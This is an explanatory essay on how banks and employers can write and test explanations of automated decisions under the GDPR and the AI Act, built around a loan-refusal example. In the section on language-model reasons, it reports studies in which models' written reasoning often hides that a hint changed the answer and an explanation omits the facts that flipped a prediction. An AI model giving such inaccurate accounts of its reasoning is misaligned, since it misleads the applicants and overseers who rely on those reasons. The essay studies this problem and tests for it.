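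Every figure follows from the rule, so the letter is true if the bank used that rule and those data. The applicant can understand it without algebra. She can correct the missed payment, contest the decision or wait until February 2028. She can also challenge the rule itself, for example by asking why her time at an address should matter. The bank should also explain this, as it does for missed payments.

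In paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union came close to approving this kind of letter. It said the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. But the Court left that assessment to the Vienna court, limited the remark to profiling like that in CK's case, and presented this type of explanation as one possibility among others.

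A bank should therefore not read paragraph 62 as permission to send a single counterfactual, because the applicant must still be able to see which of her data the system used. If the bank wrote only that it would have approved the loan with an income of €3,450, she would not learn that her address and a missed payment also counted. The third letter avoids this by listing all the data with their values.

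### What counterfactuals leave out

Most refusals have many counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which to send. A counterfactual can also combine changes. The applicant would have scored exactly 500 with an income of €2,700 and seven years at her address. If the missed payment were an error and the bank mentioned only income, its explanation would be true, but she would not learn of a mistake that one phone call could have corrected. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. A bank that has to shorten its letter should keep the ones most likely to reveal an error, especially in data from other sources.

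People cannot act on every counterfactual. For example, a person cannot quickly add seven years at an address. Górski contrasts the useless advice to be younger with the advice to cancel some credit cards, which a person can follow. Explanations that identify something the person can do are called *actionable recourse*. But a counterfactual that is useless as advice may still be important for contesting a decision. The law student could not become white, for example, but she could ask why her race had affected the prediction.

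Even practical advice can fail, because a counterfactual assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays €3,450. Her time at her address falls to zero, she scores 488, and the bank refuses her again. After the move, she would have needed €3,750. Wachter and colleagues accept that such links between items can make counterfactuals less useful as advice, but defend treating each item separately when the aim is to find errors. Correcting a wrongly recorded payment does not change anyone's income, so the statement about the missed payment is more reliable than the one about income.

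The bank may also change its rule before she applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that organisations could contractually promise the desired result to anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. Without such a promise, the bank should warn her that the rule may change. The third letter gives this warning only weakly, with the phrase "under our current rule". The bank should also calculate the counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model, because a later version may give different answers.

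Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that after-the-fact explanations of complex models are reliable enough for finding or overturning unfair decisions. Douglas mainly criticizes methods that estimate a model's reasoning. A counterfactual is less vulnerable to this criticism because the bank can run the altered application through the same model and check whether the result changes.

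But a correct counterfactual does not show that the rule was lawful. "With nine years at your address, we would have approved the loan" can be true even if the law does not allow the bank to count years at an address. Under Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski quotes, lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The applicant could argue that her time at an address is not such a circumstance. She might also suspect that the rule disadvantages recent immigrants, but her counterfactuals would not show how it affects them as a group.

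A counterfactual may show that race or sex influenced a decision, but Wachter and colleagues note that this influence does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because it may be justified. A system can also be unfair even if the letter does not mention race, since other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for it.

### When a person made the final decision

A bank can run its scoring system again with different data, but it cannot do the same with a loan officer. Suppose an officer saw the applicant's score of 458, read her file and refused the loan. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved your application" would then be a guess. The bank can be sure only that her score would have been 508. It should therefore separate what the system did from what the officer did:

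> A loan officer refused your application on 4 December. Before opening your file, she saw that our scoring system had given you 458 points. We normally require 500, but officers can approve a loan below that if they record a reason. They approved 30 of the last 120 applications that scored between 450 and 499. She refused yours mainly because your rent of €1,150 would leave you too little for the repayments. She also noted a missed payment in the credit register, which had lowered your score by 50 points. Without it, you would have scored 508. We approve most applications with that score, but we cannot be sure that she would have approved yours, because your rent would have been the same.

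The applicant can dispute the rent figure, the missed payment or the officer's view of what the applicant can afford. To write this letter, the bank needs a note the officer made at the time, covering when she saw the score, what else she read and why she did or didn't follow the score.

The officer may also need the provider's help. In Demkova's example for MediaLaws, the officer who refuses the traveller cannot tell on their own whether discriminatory profiling produced the system's output. Demkova would therefore require authorities to consult the provider before explaining such a decision. Article 86 does not mention the provider, so such consultation depends on a generous reading of the article or on a contract. EU law separately requires public authorities to give reasons for their decisions. Those reasons must let the person judge whether an appeal is worthwhile and let a court review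 the decision. Demkova would hold Article 86 explanations to the same standard.

A person can also become involved later, when an applicant contests an automatic refusal and a human reviewer reassesses her case. Wachter and colleagues point out that the reviewer's new decision is no longer based solely on automated processing, so an applicant who uses one of the GDPR's safeguards may lose their protection against the new decision. For a consumer loan, credit law still entitles her to an explanation if the new assessment involves the score. A rejected job candidate would have to rely on Article 86. In either case, the second letter should give the reviewer's own reasons, because a copy of the first would explain a decision that the reviewer has replaced.

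## Checking that the explanation is true to the system

A bank can write a clear letter in good faith and still be wrong about what its system did. The Court of Justice requires controllers to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so even an honest mistake can breach the GDPR. *Fidelity* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system did. The bank can measure it without involving the applicant by running the system again.

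### Testing the statements in a letter

The bank should start by reproducing the decision. The refused applicant scored 458 under a rule that gives points for income and years at an address and subtracts 50 for each missed payment. If the bank runs her application again and gets 471, it is using a different version of the model or different data, and further runs will not explain her refusal. The bank therefore needs a log of the data the system received, the score, the approval threshold and the model version.

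The bank can then rerun the system with the change the letter describes. The statement "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" is true, because the score rises to 508. This test works for any model, however complex.

A letter that only names factors takes more work to check. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes *unsound* explanations, which cite factors that did not influence the result, from *incomplete* ones, which omit factors that did. The bank tests for unsoundness by changing the factors the letter names, and for incompleteness by changing those it leaves out. For example, if the letter cites the applicant's rented flat, but she still scores 458 when the bank enters "owner", the letter is unsound. A letter has to be concise, so not every omission matters, but it should include any factor that could have reversed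 the refusal.

Testers often remove a factor instead of changing it. Most systems cannot run with a blank, so the tester has to substitute a value, and the choice of value can decide the outcome. If the bank replaces the applicant's one missed payment with the average for all applicants, 0.2, she scores 498 and the bank still refuses the loan. If it enters zero, she scores 508 and gets the loan. The tester should record the substitute and try more than one. Some substitutes also produce applicants who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 25 years, and a complex model's output for such an applicant may be arbitrary.

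The bank also has to compare the letter with its logs, because reruns do not show whether people acted on the score in the letter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the score reported to CK contradicted the refusal, a log of what the agency had sent to the phone company could have shown which score the refusal was based on. Logs can also show whether a loan officer saw the score before or after reading the file.

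### Dividing a score among the facts

Instead of testing one change at a time, a company can use *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. A common method, SHAP, uses the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The share of fact j is:

> Φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

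| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The number of facts the system uses, here three |
| S | A group of facts that does not include j; the sum covers every such group, including the empty one |
| \|S\| | The number of facts in that group |
| v(S) | The average score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the others have the values of people in a comparison group |
| v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) | How much the average score moves when the applicant's value for fact j is added |
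| The fraction | A weight that makes the result an average over every order in which the facts could be added |

The bank starts with the comparison group's average score and enters the applicant's facts one at a time, noting how far each moves the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each fact's effect.

The order matters only when facts interact. Suppose the bank took off another 20 points if someone had missed a payment and had also lived at their address for less than three years. The bank compares the applicant with someone who has the same income, has lived at their address for five years and has missed no payments. If it enters the applicant's address first, her score falls by 18 points for the address and then by 70 for the missed payment. If it enters the missed payment first, her score falls by 50 for the missed payment and then by 38 for the address. The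 Shapley shares are the averages, −28 for the address and −60 for the missed payment. They add up to −88, the difference between the two people's scores.

The bank's actual rule has no such interaction. Each share is simply the points per unit multiplied by the difference between the applicant and the comparison group's average. The bank still has to choose the group:

| Fact | The applicant | Average applicant | Share | Average approved applicant | Share |
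|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,800 | −16 | €2,500 | −4 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | −18 | 10 | −48 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −40 | 0.1 | −45 |
| Score | 458 | 532 | −74 | 555 | −97 |

Both sets of shares are arithmetically correct, but the main reason depends on the comparison. The missed payment is the main reason she scored lower than applicants in general, and she might look for proof that she paid. Her address is the main reason she scored lower than the people who got loans, and she might ask why the bank counts it at all.

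The bank's rule added and subtracted points and checked whether the total reached 500, without comparing her with either group. The comparison group is therefore part of the explanation method, not the procedure "actually applied". If a bank writes "mainly because of your time at your address" without naming the group, the applicant lacks information she needs to interpret the sentence. It would be safer to state the points for each fact and what would have changed the result. "The missed payment lowered your score by 50 points" also implies a comparison, with someone who has missed no payments, but most readers will understand that without being told.

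### Methods that disagree

Companies can choose the attribution method as well as the comparison group. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them (84%) had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

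Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. For a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in broadly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset, which has 20 facts per person instead of seven. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

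The methods give different results partly because they measure different things. SHAP compares the person with a reference group. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the person's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The bank can check the formula's fidelity by measuring how far its outputs are, on average, from the model's for the same copies. But a high fidelity score does not show which method to use, because a formula that closely matches the model near one applicant still measures something different from a comparison with all applicants.

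This is a smaller problem for engineers looking for a fault than for a bank answering someone who may sue it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt and colleagues, calls the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference group and even the model, and each choice may be defensible. In one experiment, two models gave the same answer for 94% of cases in a diabetes dataset, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the answers agreed. On the German credit data, a typical complex model produced more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Companies can also deliberately manipulate explanation methods to give misleading results.

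Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system directly. That is good advice for an authority, but an applicant usually cannot query the system, so she still depends on the explanation in the letter.

Agreement between explanation methods would not prove them right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. The explanations of a bank's model could therefore agree because the bank trained it that way.

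### Whether the explanation reveals a wrong decision

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what someone can learn about a model from an explanation of one decision. Before the explanation, the person knows the decision and perhaps the type of model, but many models of that type would have given the same decision. They call an explanation *informative* if the group of models that remain possible after it is less complex than the group that was possible before. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a group of models can fit random noise.

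Günther and colleagues proved that several popular methods fail this test unless the model meets further conditions. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals are uninformative for the broad class of smooth functions. Suppose the bank used a complex model and told the applicant that she would have scored 500 with an income of €3,450. She could not infer anything about her score at €3,550, because the score might drop sharply in between. If the bank also guaranteed that a €100 change in income never moves the score by more than four points, she would know that she would score at least 496 at €3,550. They therefore suggest that developers disclose such properties, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the person's data.

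They find it hard to imagine that the current methods are appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act. This objection is too strong for some uses. An applicant who wants to correct a wrongly recorded missed payment needs only one true statement about her own case, even if it tells her little about the rest of the model. But the objection is serious when a bank sends only a chart of SHAP shares from a complex model, because the applicant cannot work out from the chart what principles the bank applied.

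An explanation can also be faithful to a system that made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined whether counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can show that a particular decision was wrong. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost always lead to the same decision for similar people. They proved that even when an explanation conflicts with a correct human intuition, it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to the person's, not that the person's own decision was wrong.

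Suppose the applicant learns that the bank would have approved her if she had lived at her address one month longer. She objects that she should get the same answer as a nearly identical applicant who has that extra month. If she is right, the bank has misjudged one of them, but its mistake may have been approving the other applicant. The explanation therefore gives her a reason to question the refusal, but not enough to overturn it.

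Freiesleben and colleagues identify evidence that would be enough, or nearly so:

| Evidence | How it would help the applicant |
|---|---|
| Wrong data | She proves that a recorded fact is false, and the model approves her with the correct one |
| Overruling evidence | She supplies a relevant fact that the system did not consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job |
| Predictive multiplicity | The bank trains other models in the same way that perform about as well, and some of them would have approved her |

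The last of these gives a number. If 30 of 100 equally good models approve her and 70 refuse, at least 30% of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct, so the bank has little reason to be confident in the model it happened to choose.

They argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to this evidence. The argument is strongest for wrong data, which people can check through their right of access, and for overruling evidence, because Article 22(3) lets them express their point of view. It is weaker for predictive multiplicity because a bank did not "actually apply" the other models, so an applicant would have to derive a right to evidence about them from the right to contest the decision.

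In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) also think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. An applicant could then discover a wrongly recorded payment without working through the bank's formula. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar proposal but accept that such access may expose company information. Listing the data with their values, as the best of the bank's letters did, reveals many of the same errors with fewer drawbacks.

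Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that they formally comply with transparency rules but have no substantive effect. One reason he gives is that attributions are not always true to the model. His main complaint is that consumers cannot use these explanations. He supports this with legal argument and earlier studies, some of them his own, but reports no new measurements. His criticism applies more to a raw list of weights than to a letter whose statements the bank has tested.

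### Reasons stated by a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can rank job applications and write a reason for each rejection. An employer might copy that reason into its letter, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what determined the ranking.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer the user seemed to favour, in a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. In a 2025 study that Young cites, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

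These percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The models date from early 2026 or before, so an employer cannot assume the same rate for a newer model.

The answer the user sees may reveal even less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword count that found acknowledgment of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Counting keywords is crude, since a text can mention the hint without indicating that the hint decided the answer. But an employer that keeps only the answers may lose the best written clue to what influenced them.

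*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do, but it also includes a misleading explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited mainly the person's occupation. When the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced, the prediction reversed, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. They changed both facts at once, so the example does not show which one mattered. An employer running this kind of test should also change each fact separately.

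Language models are also difficult to check because adding any text can change their answer. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models quiz questions with a profile of each possible answer. He asked the models to choose an answer and say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. He then added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. As a control, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

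In one group of models, adding the missing fact had a real effect. When only one of the two additions made the model switch to the rejected answer, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the other addition. A second group showed no clear effect. An irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected answer's profile than to a profile the model had not mentioned, and this was the clearest result. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

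An employer can use the same design. Suppose the model's stated reason for ranking a candidate low is that she has no driving licence. The employer first checks that her CV does not mention one. It then runs the ranking twice more, once with a licence added to the CV and once with something irrelevant added instead, such as a hobby. If both additions move her up equally, the licence was probably not the reason. Some models give different answers to identical input, so the employer may need to repeat each run.

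Other organisations let ordinary rules make the decision and use a language model only to write the letter. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications for credit decisions, with logical rules to support them. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested how well 20 models explained refusals under seven sets of rules, including rules for American welfare benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in savings and also owned a home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. The model mentioned only the savings. That was true, but if the family spent its savings and applied again, it would still be refused because it owned a home.

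Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations and calculated whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the refusal. When several independent rules barred a person, checking whether the cited reason was correct was no better than chance at predicting whether the refusal could be reversed. For 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, changing the cited facts would still have left the person refused. The strongest commercial models did much better, succeeding on 92% to 99% of refusals with more than one cause, but six of the nine strongest set-ups fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons.

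These rates come from generated cases, so they do not show how often real applicants receive such letters. They do show that an agency should check that the stated reason is true and also rerun the rules with the change its letter suggests. Arunkumar V recommends building the explanation from the rules. An agency could have its software find every reason for the refusal and use the language model only for the wording.

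### Whether a simpler model solves the problem

Many of these difficulties seem to disappear if the organisation uses a model that people can read. With the bank's three-fact rule, nobody has to estimate what the system did. Mathematical results largely support this. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP recovers the true weights of a model that only adds up separate effects, and they proved that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees.

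But the two sets of shares for the refused applicant came from such a simple rule, and knowing the whole formula did not settle whether the missed payment or the address was the main reason. Krishna and colleagues also found that explanation methods disagreed about logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, though usually no more than they did about neural networks.

Simple models also leave the bank with a choice of counterfactuals. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found many counterfactuals that changed a single fact when they used linear regression, and none when they used a more complex model with a similar error rate. They expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research testing this where the parties had opposing interests.

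A simple model does let the bank avoid attribution altogether. The bank can write that the applicant started with 400 points, gained 96 for her income and 12 for her time at her address, and lost 50 for a missed payment. That statement describes the procedure the bank applied and does not depend on a comparison group. It becomes less practical as the number of facts grows, because an applicant would find a sum of 200 terms hard to follow, even though a computer can calculate it easily.

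Even when a rule is readable, the data fed into it may be wrong, and two equally accurate simple rules may give different results for the same person. The letter explaining the decision can also be wrong. The rules that barred the family from public housing were short and fully known, yet the explanation left out one of them.

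## Checking that the recipient can understand and use it

A bank can rerun its system to confirm that a letter is true, but it has to test the letter on people to find out whether applicants understand it and can use it. The easiest test is to ask readers whether the letter was clear, but their answers can be misleading.

A reader may be satisfied with a letter explaining a decision, or feel that she understands it, without being able to answer questions about it. Even if she answers them correctly, she may miss an error in the letter, or spot the error without knowing how to get the decision changed. Spotting errors and knowing how to get a decision changed matter most legally, because the Court of Justice tied the GDPR explanation to contesting a decision, but both are harder to measure than satisfaction.

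### Confident readers who miss errors

In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of credit decisions made by an algorithm. 8,860 UK adults each pretended that five imaginary credit applications were their own, and accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision on each. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

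The algorithm had decided two applications correctly and wrongly refused three. The first refusal relied on a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. The second was based only on debt collection accounts and did not take account of favourable facts, such as an income of £180,000. The third did not take account of relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The plainest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but did not indicate which data had counted. Another listed only the data the algorithm had used and how important each item was. A third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to the third. The plainest and the fullest explanations produced these results:

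| Participants who… | All available data | Data used, their importance and the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| found the information helpful | 92% | 93% |
| thought it was sufficient | 62% | 78% |
| felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |
| knew which fact mattered most | 67% | 85% |
| knew what role the algorithm played | 46% | 34% |
| challenged the refusal based on a false record | 92% | 93% |
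| challenged the refusal based only on debt collection accounts | 77% | 59% |
| challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 31% |

People who saw the rule were more confident and better at naming the most important fact, but much worse at noticing that the algorithm had used bad logic. The rule itself was partly responsible. When the researchers added it to an otherwise identical explanation, the share who challenged the second wrong refusal fell from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that readers checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

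The plain list also had the best average over all five applications, 82% against 75% for the fullest explanation. That ranking depends on the mix of cases, because two of the three errors were errors of logic. If all three had been false records, the plain list would have had no advantage. The errors of logic are also debatable. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it conflicted with their prediction of whether the person would miss a payment, but a real lender might have good reason to refuse a high earner with debts in collection. The false record was the only error that participants could check against the applicant's profile.

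A bank cannot use these results to justify sending only a list of all its data, because an applicant must be able to understand which data the system used. The bank could instead name the data the system used and add a sentence about what it ignored, such as "The system did not consider your savings or your rent." None of the four explanations did both, so the bank would have to test whether the added sentence helps.

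The question about the algorithm's role matters because Article 86 of the AI Act requires deployers to explain that role. The correct answer was that the algorithm compared applicants with similar people and flagged risky ones for manual review. Fewer than half of the participants chose this answer, whichever explanation they had seen. Deployers should therefore not assume that readers will understand a sentence about the system's role just because it is short.

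A disclosure can influence people's decisions even when they misunderstand it. In another experiment by the FCA, people poorly understood the annual percentage rate (APR), the standard figure for the cost of borrowing. Many still used it to choose between products, assuming that a lower rate meant a lower total cost. However, a loan with a lower rate can cost more in total if it runs for longer.

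### Explanations that reassure people

French customers who buy life insurance online often get a recommendation from a *robo-advisor*, software that gives automated financial advice. The law requires an explanation of the recommendation based on the customer's characteristics, so that the customer can make a fully informed decision. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) tested whether such explanations achieve this. The researchers interviewed non-experts and regulators about what customers need, then ran a large experiment with Robex, a simplified robo-advisor they built. Bertrand planned the experiment for 600 potential customers, including a control group.

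Some participants received mainly text explanations, which the researchers called "dialogic", and others received mainly graphics. Neither kind improved understanding or *appropriate reliance* (following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones) compared with no explanation. The dialogic explanations did increase trust in the recommendations, sometimes to the customer's detriment. This is strong evidence against assuming that an explanation works because the law requires it, although choosing a product is a different task from contesting a refused application.

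Even an explanation with no content may increase trust. Psychologists had already found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason adds no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software that recommends food, comparing a real explanation, an empty or "placebic" one, and none at all. The empty explanation produced about as much trust as the real one. But the study had only 30 participants across the three groups, too few to rule out a considerable difference between real and empty explanations.

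In a much larger study from 2026, people who received an explanation were more confident in the process and less inclined to appeal. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November, researchers at two Dublin universities asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 for people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 for those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

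The release presents this as good news for courts, which it is only if the explanations put people off hopeless appeals rather than appeals that would have succeeded. To tell which, the researchers would have to compare correct rulings with incorrect ones, as the FCA did with credit decisions. Trust may also be a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust, and a courteous letter can show respect without giving any reasons. Metikoš's fear that explanations could act as a sedative now has some experimental support, at least for imagined cases.

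Gyevnar and colleagues expected measures of trust and intelligibility to be essential when an explanation's readers are not experts. These experiments suggest leaving out measures of trust, or at least never using them alone.

Trust is likely to be an even worse guide when a language model writes the letter, because the model can write fluent, considerate prose about any reason, including a false one. The FCA's participants read tables, so their results do not show how well people spot errors in such prose.

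### What explainability research has measured

Explainable AI, the research field that develops explanation methods, offers companies less help with this check than its size suggests. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most academic work meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

One reason may be that technical papers on explainability rarely define formally what an explanation should achieve. *Position* (2026) analysed 617 such papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method but only 11% included a formal definition of this kind. A paper that never defines its method's purpose gives a company little help in judging whether the method serves a legal purpose. The percentages are approximate because a language model helped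 to select the papers, and the sample leaves out law journals and conferences on human-computer interaction.

*The explanation dialogues*, published in January 2025, asked legal scholars to assess some of these methods for explaining automated decisions, using a questionnaire and follow-up interviews. It could not conclude that any one of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars found problems with the explanations' clarity and content. Whether they thought an explanation complied depended closely on whether it let people exercise their rights, and the Court of Justice adopted much the same criterion a month later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But scholars can only predict whether an applicant could use an explanation, and the FCA's results show how easily such a prediction could go wrong.

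### Whether the reader can change the result

An applicant whose data are correct may care less about contesting the refusal than about getting a loan next time. Finding the best change for her to make, known as *algorithmic recourse*, means solving this problem:

> minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in A, subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here x is her current data, x′ is her data after the change, f is the scoring system and t is the minimum score for approval. The set A contains only changes she can make, and c measures how much money, time or effort a change would take her. The counterfactual search described earlier has no such set unless the bank adds one. Its statistical distance is a poor substitute for c because it does not measure how hard a change would be for a particular applicant.

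The refused applicant scored 458 and needed 500. Her options look different once cost replaces distance:

| Change | Can she make it? | What it would cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the missed payment | Only if the record is wrong | Finding proof and sending it to the bank |
| Let the missed payment expire | Yes, by waiting | No loan until February 2028 |
| Earn €1,050 more a month | Perhaps | Whatever it takes to get a 44% pay rise |
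| Stay at her address for seven more years | Perhaps | Seven years without moving, even for a better job |

The bank can fill in most of the second column but has to guess at much of the third. A nurse on a fixed pay scale and a freelancer who turns down work could have the same income but very different chances of raising it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that attempts to fix this kind of problem can violate people's autonomy even when they are meant to enhance it, and give the decision maker more power. To rank the options properly, for example, the bank would have to ask the applicant about her job prospects and plans to move, or decide for her which sacrifice is reasonable.

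It is better to let her choose from several options, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. *The Hidden Assumptions* also calls for decision makers to disclose, at a minimum, how they generate their explanations. The bank could do this in a sentence: "We have listed the changes closest to your current data, but others may be easier for you."

Recourse also has to remain valid when the model changes. If the applicant waits until February 2028, she will have lived at her address for three years and will score 514 under the current rule. But if the bank has raised its minimum to 520 by then, it will refuse her again even though she did what the letter suggested.

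The bank could build in a margin by telling applicants how to reach 520 now. But the applicant would then need a pay rise of €1,550 instead of €1,050, and might give up on a loan she could have had. The bank could instead honour the old rule for a fixed period, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, and bear the cost of the change itself. At the very least, whenever it updates the model, it can take the past year's letters, enter the changes they describe and count how many of those applicants the new model would refuse. It should write to them before they spend more time or money on outdated advice.

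Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 expressly entitles applicants to be told how to get approved, so a letter that lets the applicant understand and contest the decision may comply without that advice. If the bank does give advice, however, the applicant may rely on it, so it has to be true.

### A test with planted errors

A bank can adapt the FCA's method to test its own letters. It should recruit people who resemble its applicants in age, education and first language, not its own employees. Each participant gets an invented file with documents such as payslips and bank statements, and a letter refusing a loan. For some participants, the letter contradicts the file. It might mention a missed phone bill when the bank statement shows that the person paid on time. The bank should never plant errors in letters to real applicants.

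Participants then answer in their own words:

1. Why did the bank refuse the loan?
2. What part did the scoring system play, and what part did the staff play?
3. Is anything in the letter wrong or unfair? If so, what would you ask the bank to correct or reconsider?
4. What would you do next if you still wanted the loan?

Questions about satisfaction and confidence should come last so that they don't influence the other answers. Open questions are harder to mark than the FCA's, which had participants accept or challenge a decision and pick a reason from a list. But open questions are closer to real life, where applicants get no list of possible objections.

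Some participants must receive a letter without an error, because otherwise a letter that made everyone suspicious would appear to work perfectly. In the FCA's experiment, 31% of those who saw the exact rule challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts, but about 7% also challenged the correct refusal. The 24-point difference is a better measure than the 31% of how well they told the two refusals apart. The bank should count an objection as a false alarm only if the reader disputes a true fact, because a reader who asks why years at an address should matter has understood the letter well.

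The bank also needs a comparison letter. The vague one from earlier, which said only that the system had weighed the applicant's data, would do. With 100 readers in each of four groups, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Letter | Readers who found the planted error | Readers who disputed a true fact |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the data and their effect on the score | 78 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
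| Says only that the system weighed the data | 12 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The first letter helps readers detect this error. The second barely does, because its readers were almost as likely to object when nothing was wrong as when the error was present. The bank should prefer the first even if readers rated the second as friendlier and clearer.

The test should also include a second kind of error, such as a rule that ignores a large part of the applicant's income. The FCA found that an explanation can help people spot false records but make it harder for them to spot faulty rules, so a test with only one kind of error could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a letter helps applicants.

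With 100 readers, a result of 78% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A small trial run helps the bank decide how many readers to test. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) based its sample size on a trial run in which 87.5% of judgements were correct.

Such a test can make a letter seem more effective than it is, because participants concentrate on it and may suspect a trick, while a real applicant may be upset and skim it. But the applicant knows her own life better than a volunteer knows an invented file, so she may notice a false entry more quickly.

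### What counts as failure

The bank should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. A letter clearly fails if its readers find errors no more often than readers of the vague letter, because the additional information hasn't helped them do so. It also fails if many readers would take a harmful step, such as looking for a second job when they should be disputing a false record. Beyond that, the bank has to set its own standard. It might, for example, require three-quarters of readers to find a false entry and explain what they would do about it.

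The law calls for "clear", "meaningful" and "intelligible" explanations but sets no percentage of people who must understand them. A percentage would also fit awkwardly with an individual right. If 90 of 100 readers understand a bank's letter, a court may still hear a complaint from one of the other ten, and it will read the letter for itself. Good test results would be useful evidence, but they would not guarantee that the bank wins.

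Deployers could object that judging an explanation by whether the recipient understands it makes them responsible for things they cannot control, such as whether a bank's applicant reads carefully, speaks the language well or wants to accept the answer. If one confused reader were enough to prove a breach, any letter could put a bank in breach, and banks might respond with simplified letters that leave out the details an applicant needs to find an error.

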